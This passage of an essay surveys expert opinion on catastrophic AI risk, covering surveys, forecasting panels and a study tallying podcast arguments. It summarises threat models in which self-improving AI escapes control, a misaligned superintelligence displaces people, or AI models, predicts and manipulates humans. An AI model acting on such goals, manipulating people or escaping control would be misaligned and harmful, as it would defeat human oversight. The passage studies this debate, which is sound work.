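A danger can be real even when experts disagree about it. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

### Newer surveys and panels

AI Impacts describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the title of its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024). This survey is the source of the estimate that AI would not solve a famous mathematical problem until about 2054.

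The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has collected forecasts since 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert on the panel expects 23 per cent of its members to say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism. The two differ because an expert could be certain that 23 per cent of members will choose the rapid scenario, and so see no chance that most of them will.

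Researchers' views on policy may have changed more. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so part of the apparent change may not be real.

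People give a different picture when they describe their worries in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British responsible AI research programme RAI UK, draws on thousands of written responses from researchers. The person who sorted most of them found that the researchers' concerns were more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. This is compatible with the numbers from AI Impacts, because a researcher can assign some probability to extinction and still mention a more immediate worry first.

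### How often people make the argument

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at the reasons people give for their opinions. They used AI models to extract arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, between 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of a sample of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. On the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence, the interviews contained 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. These are some of the arguments behind the pessimistic conclusions:

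| Argument | Times made | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals has no place for people | 14 | 12 |
| Technology outgrows people's ability to control it | 11 | 10 |
| AI that improves itself escapes control | 10 | 10 |
| AI makes people obsolete and takes their place | 7 | 6 |
| A large gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 |
| People can't understand alien minds, which can therefore dominate them | 5 | 4 |

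Only the last of these arguments goes directly from humans not understanding the machine to humans being ruled by it, and only four speakers made it. The argument from a gap in intelligence has just one more instance. It depends on how well the machine understands people, because the danger is that the machine can model, predict and exploit them. Even people who fully understood the machine could be easy for it to manipulate.

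The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and a rare argument may still be a good one. But the numbers suggest that people who fear superhuman AI mostly do so for other reasons, such as its goals or the speed of its progress.

Koçak and colleagues also looked for the points where optimists and pessimists first disagreed. About 40 per cent of these concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent concerned what will happen, and only 11 per cent concerned values.

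One of the pairs Koçak and colleagues compared was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people can manage the risk. In the argument they examined, Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require complex software that changes itself to run for a century or more without a single serious bug. This argument does not rely on the claim that people can't understand the AI. He and LeCun disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one, and whether countermeasures that worked against earlier technologies would work when people get no second chance. Todd's findings somewhat favour Yampolskiy on the first question, since safeguards would have to keep up with faster progress than most people expected.
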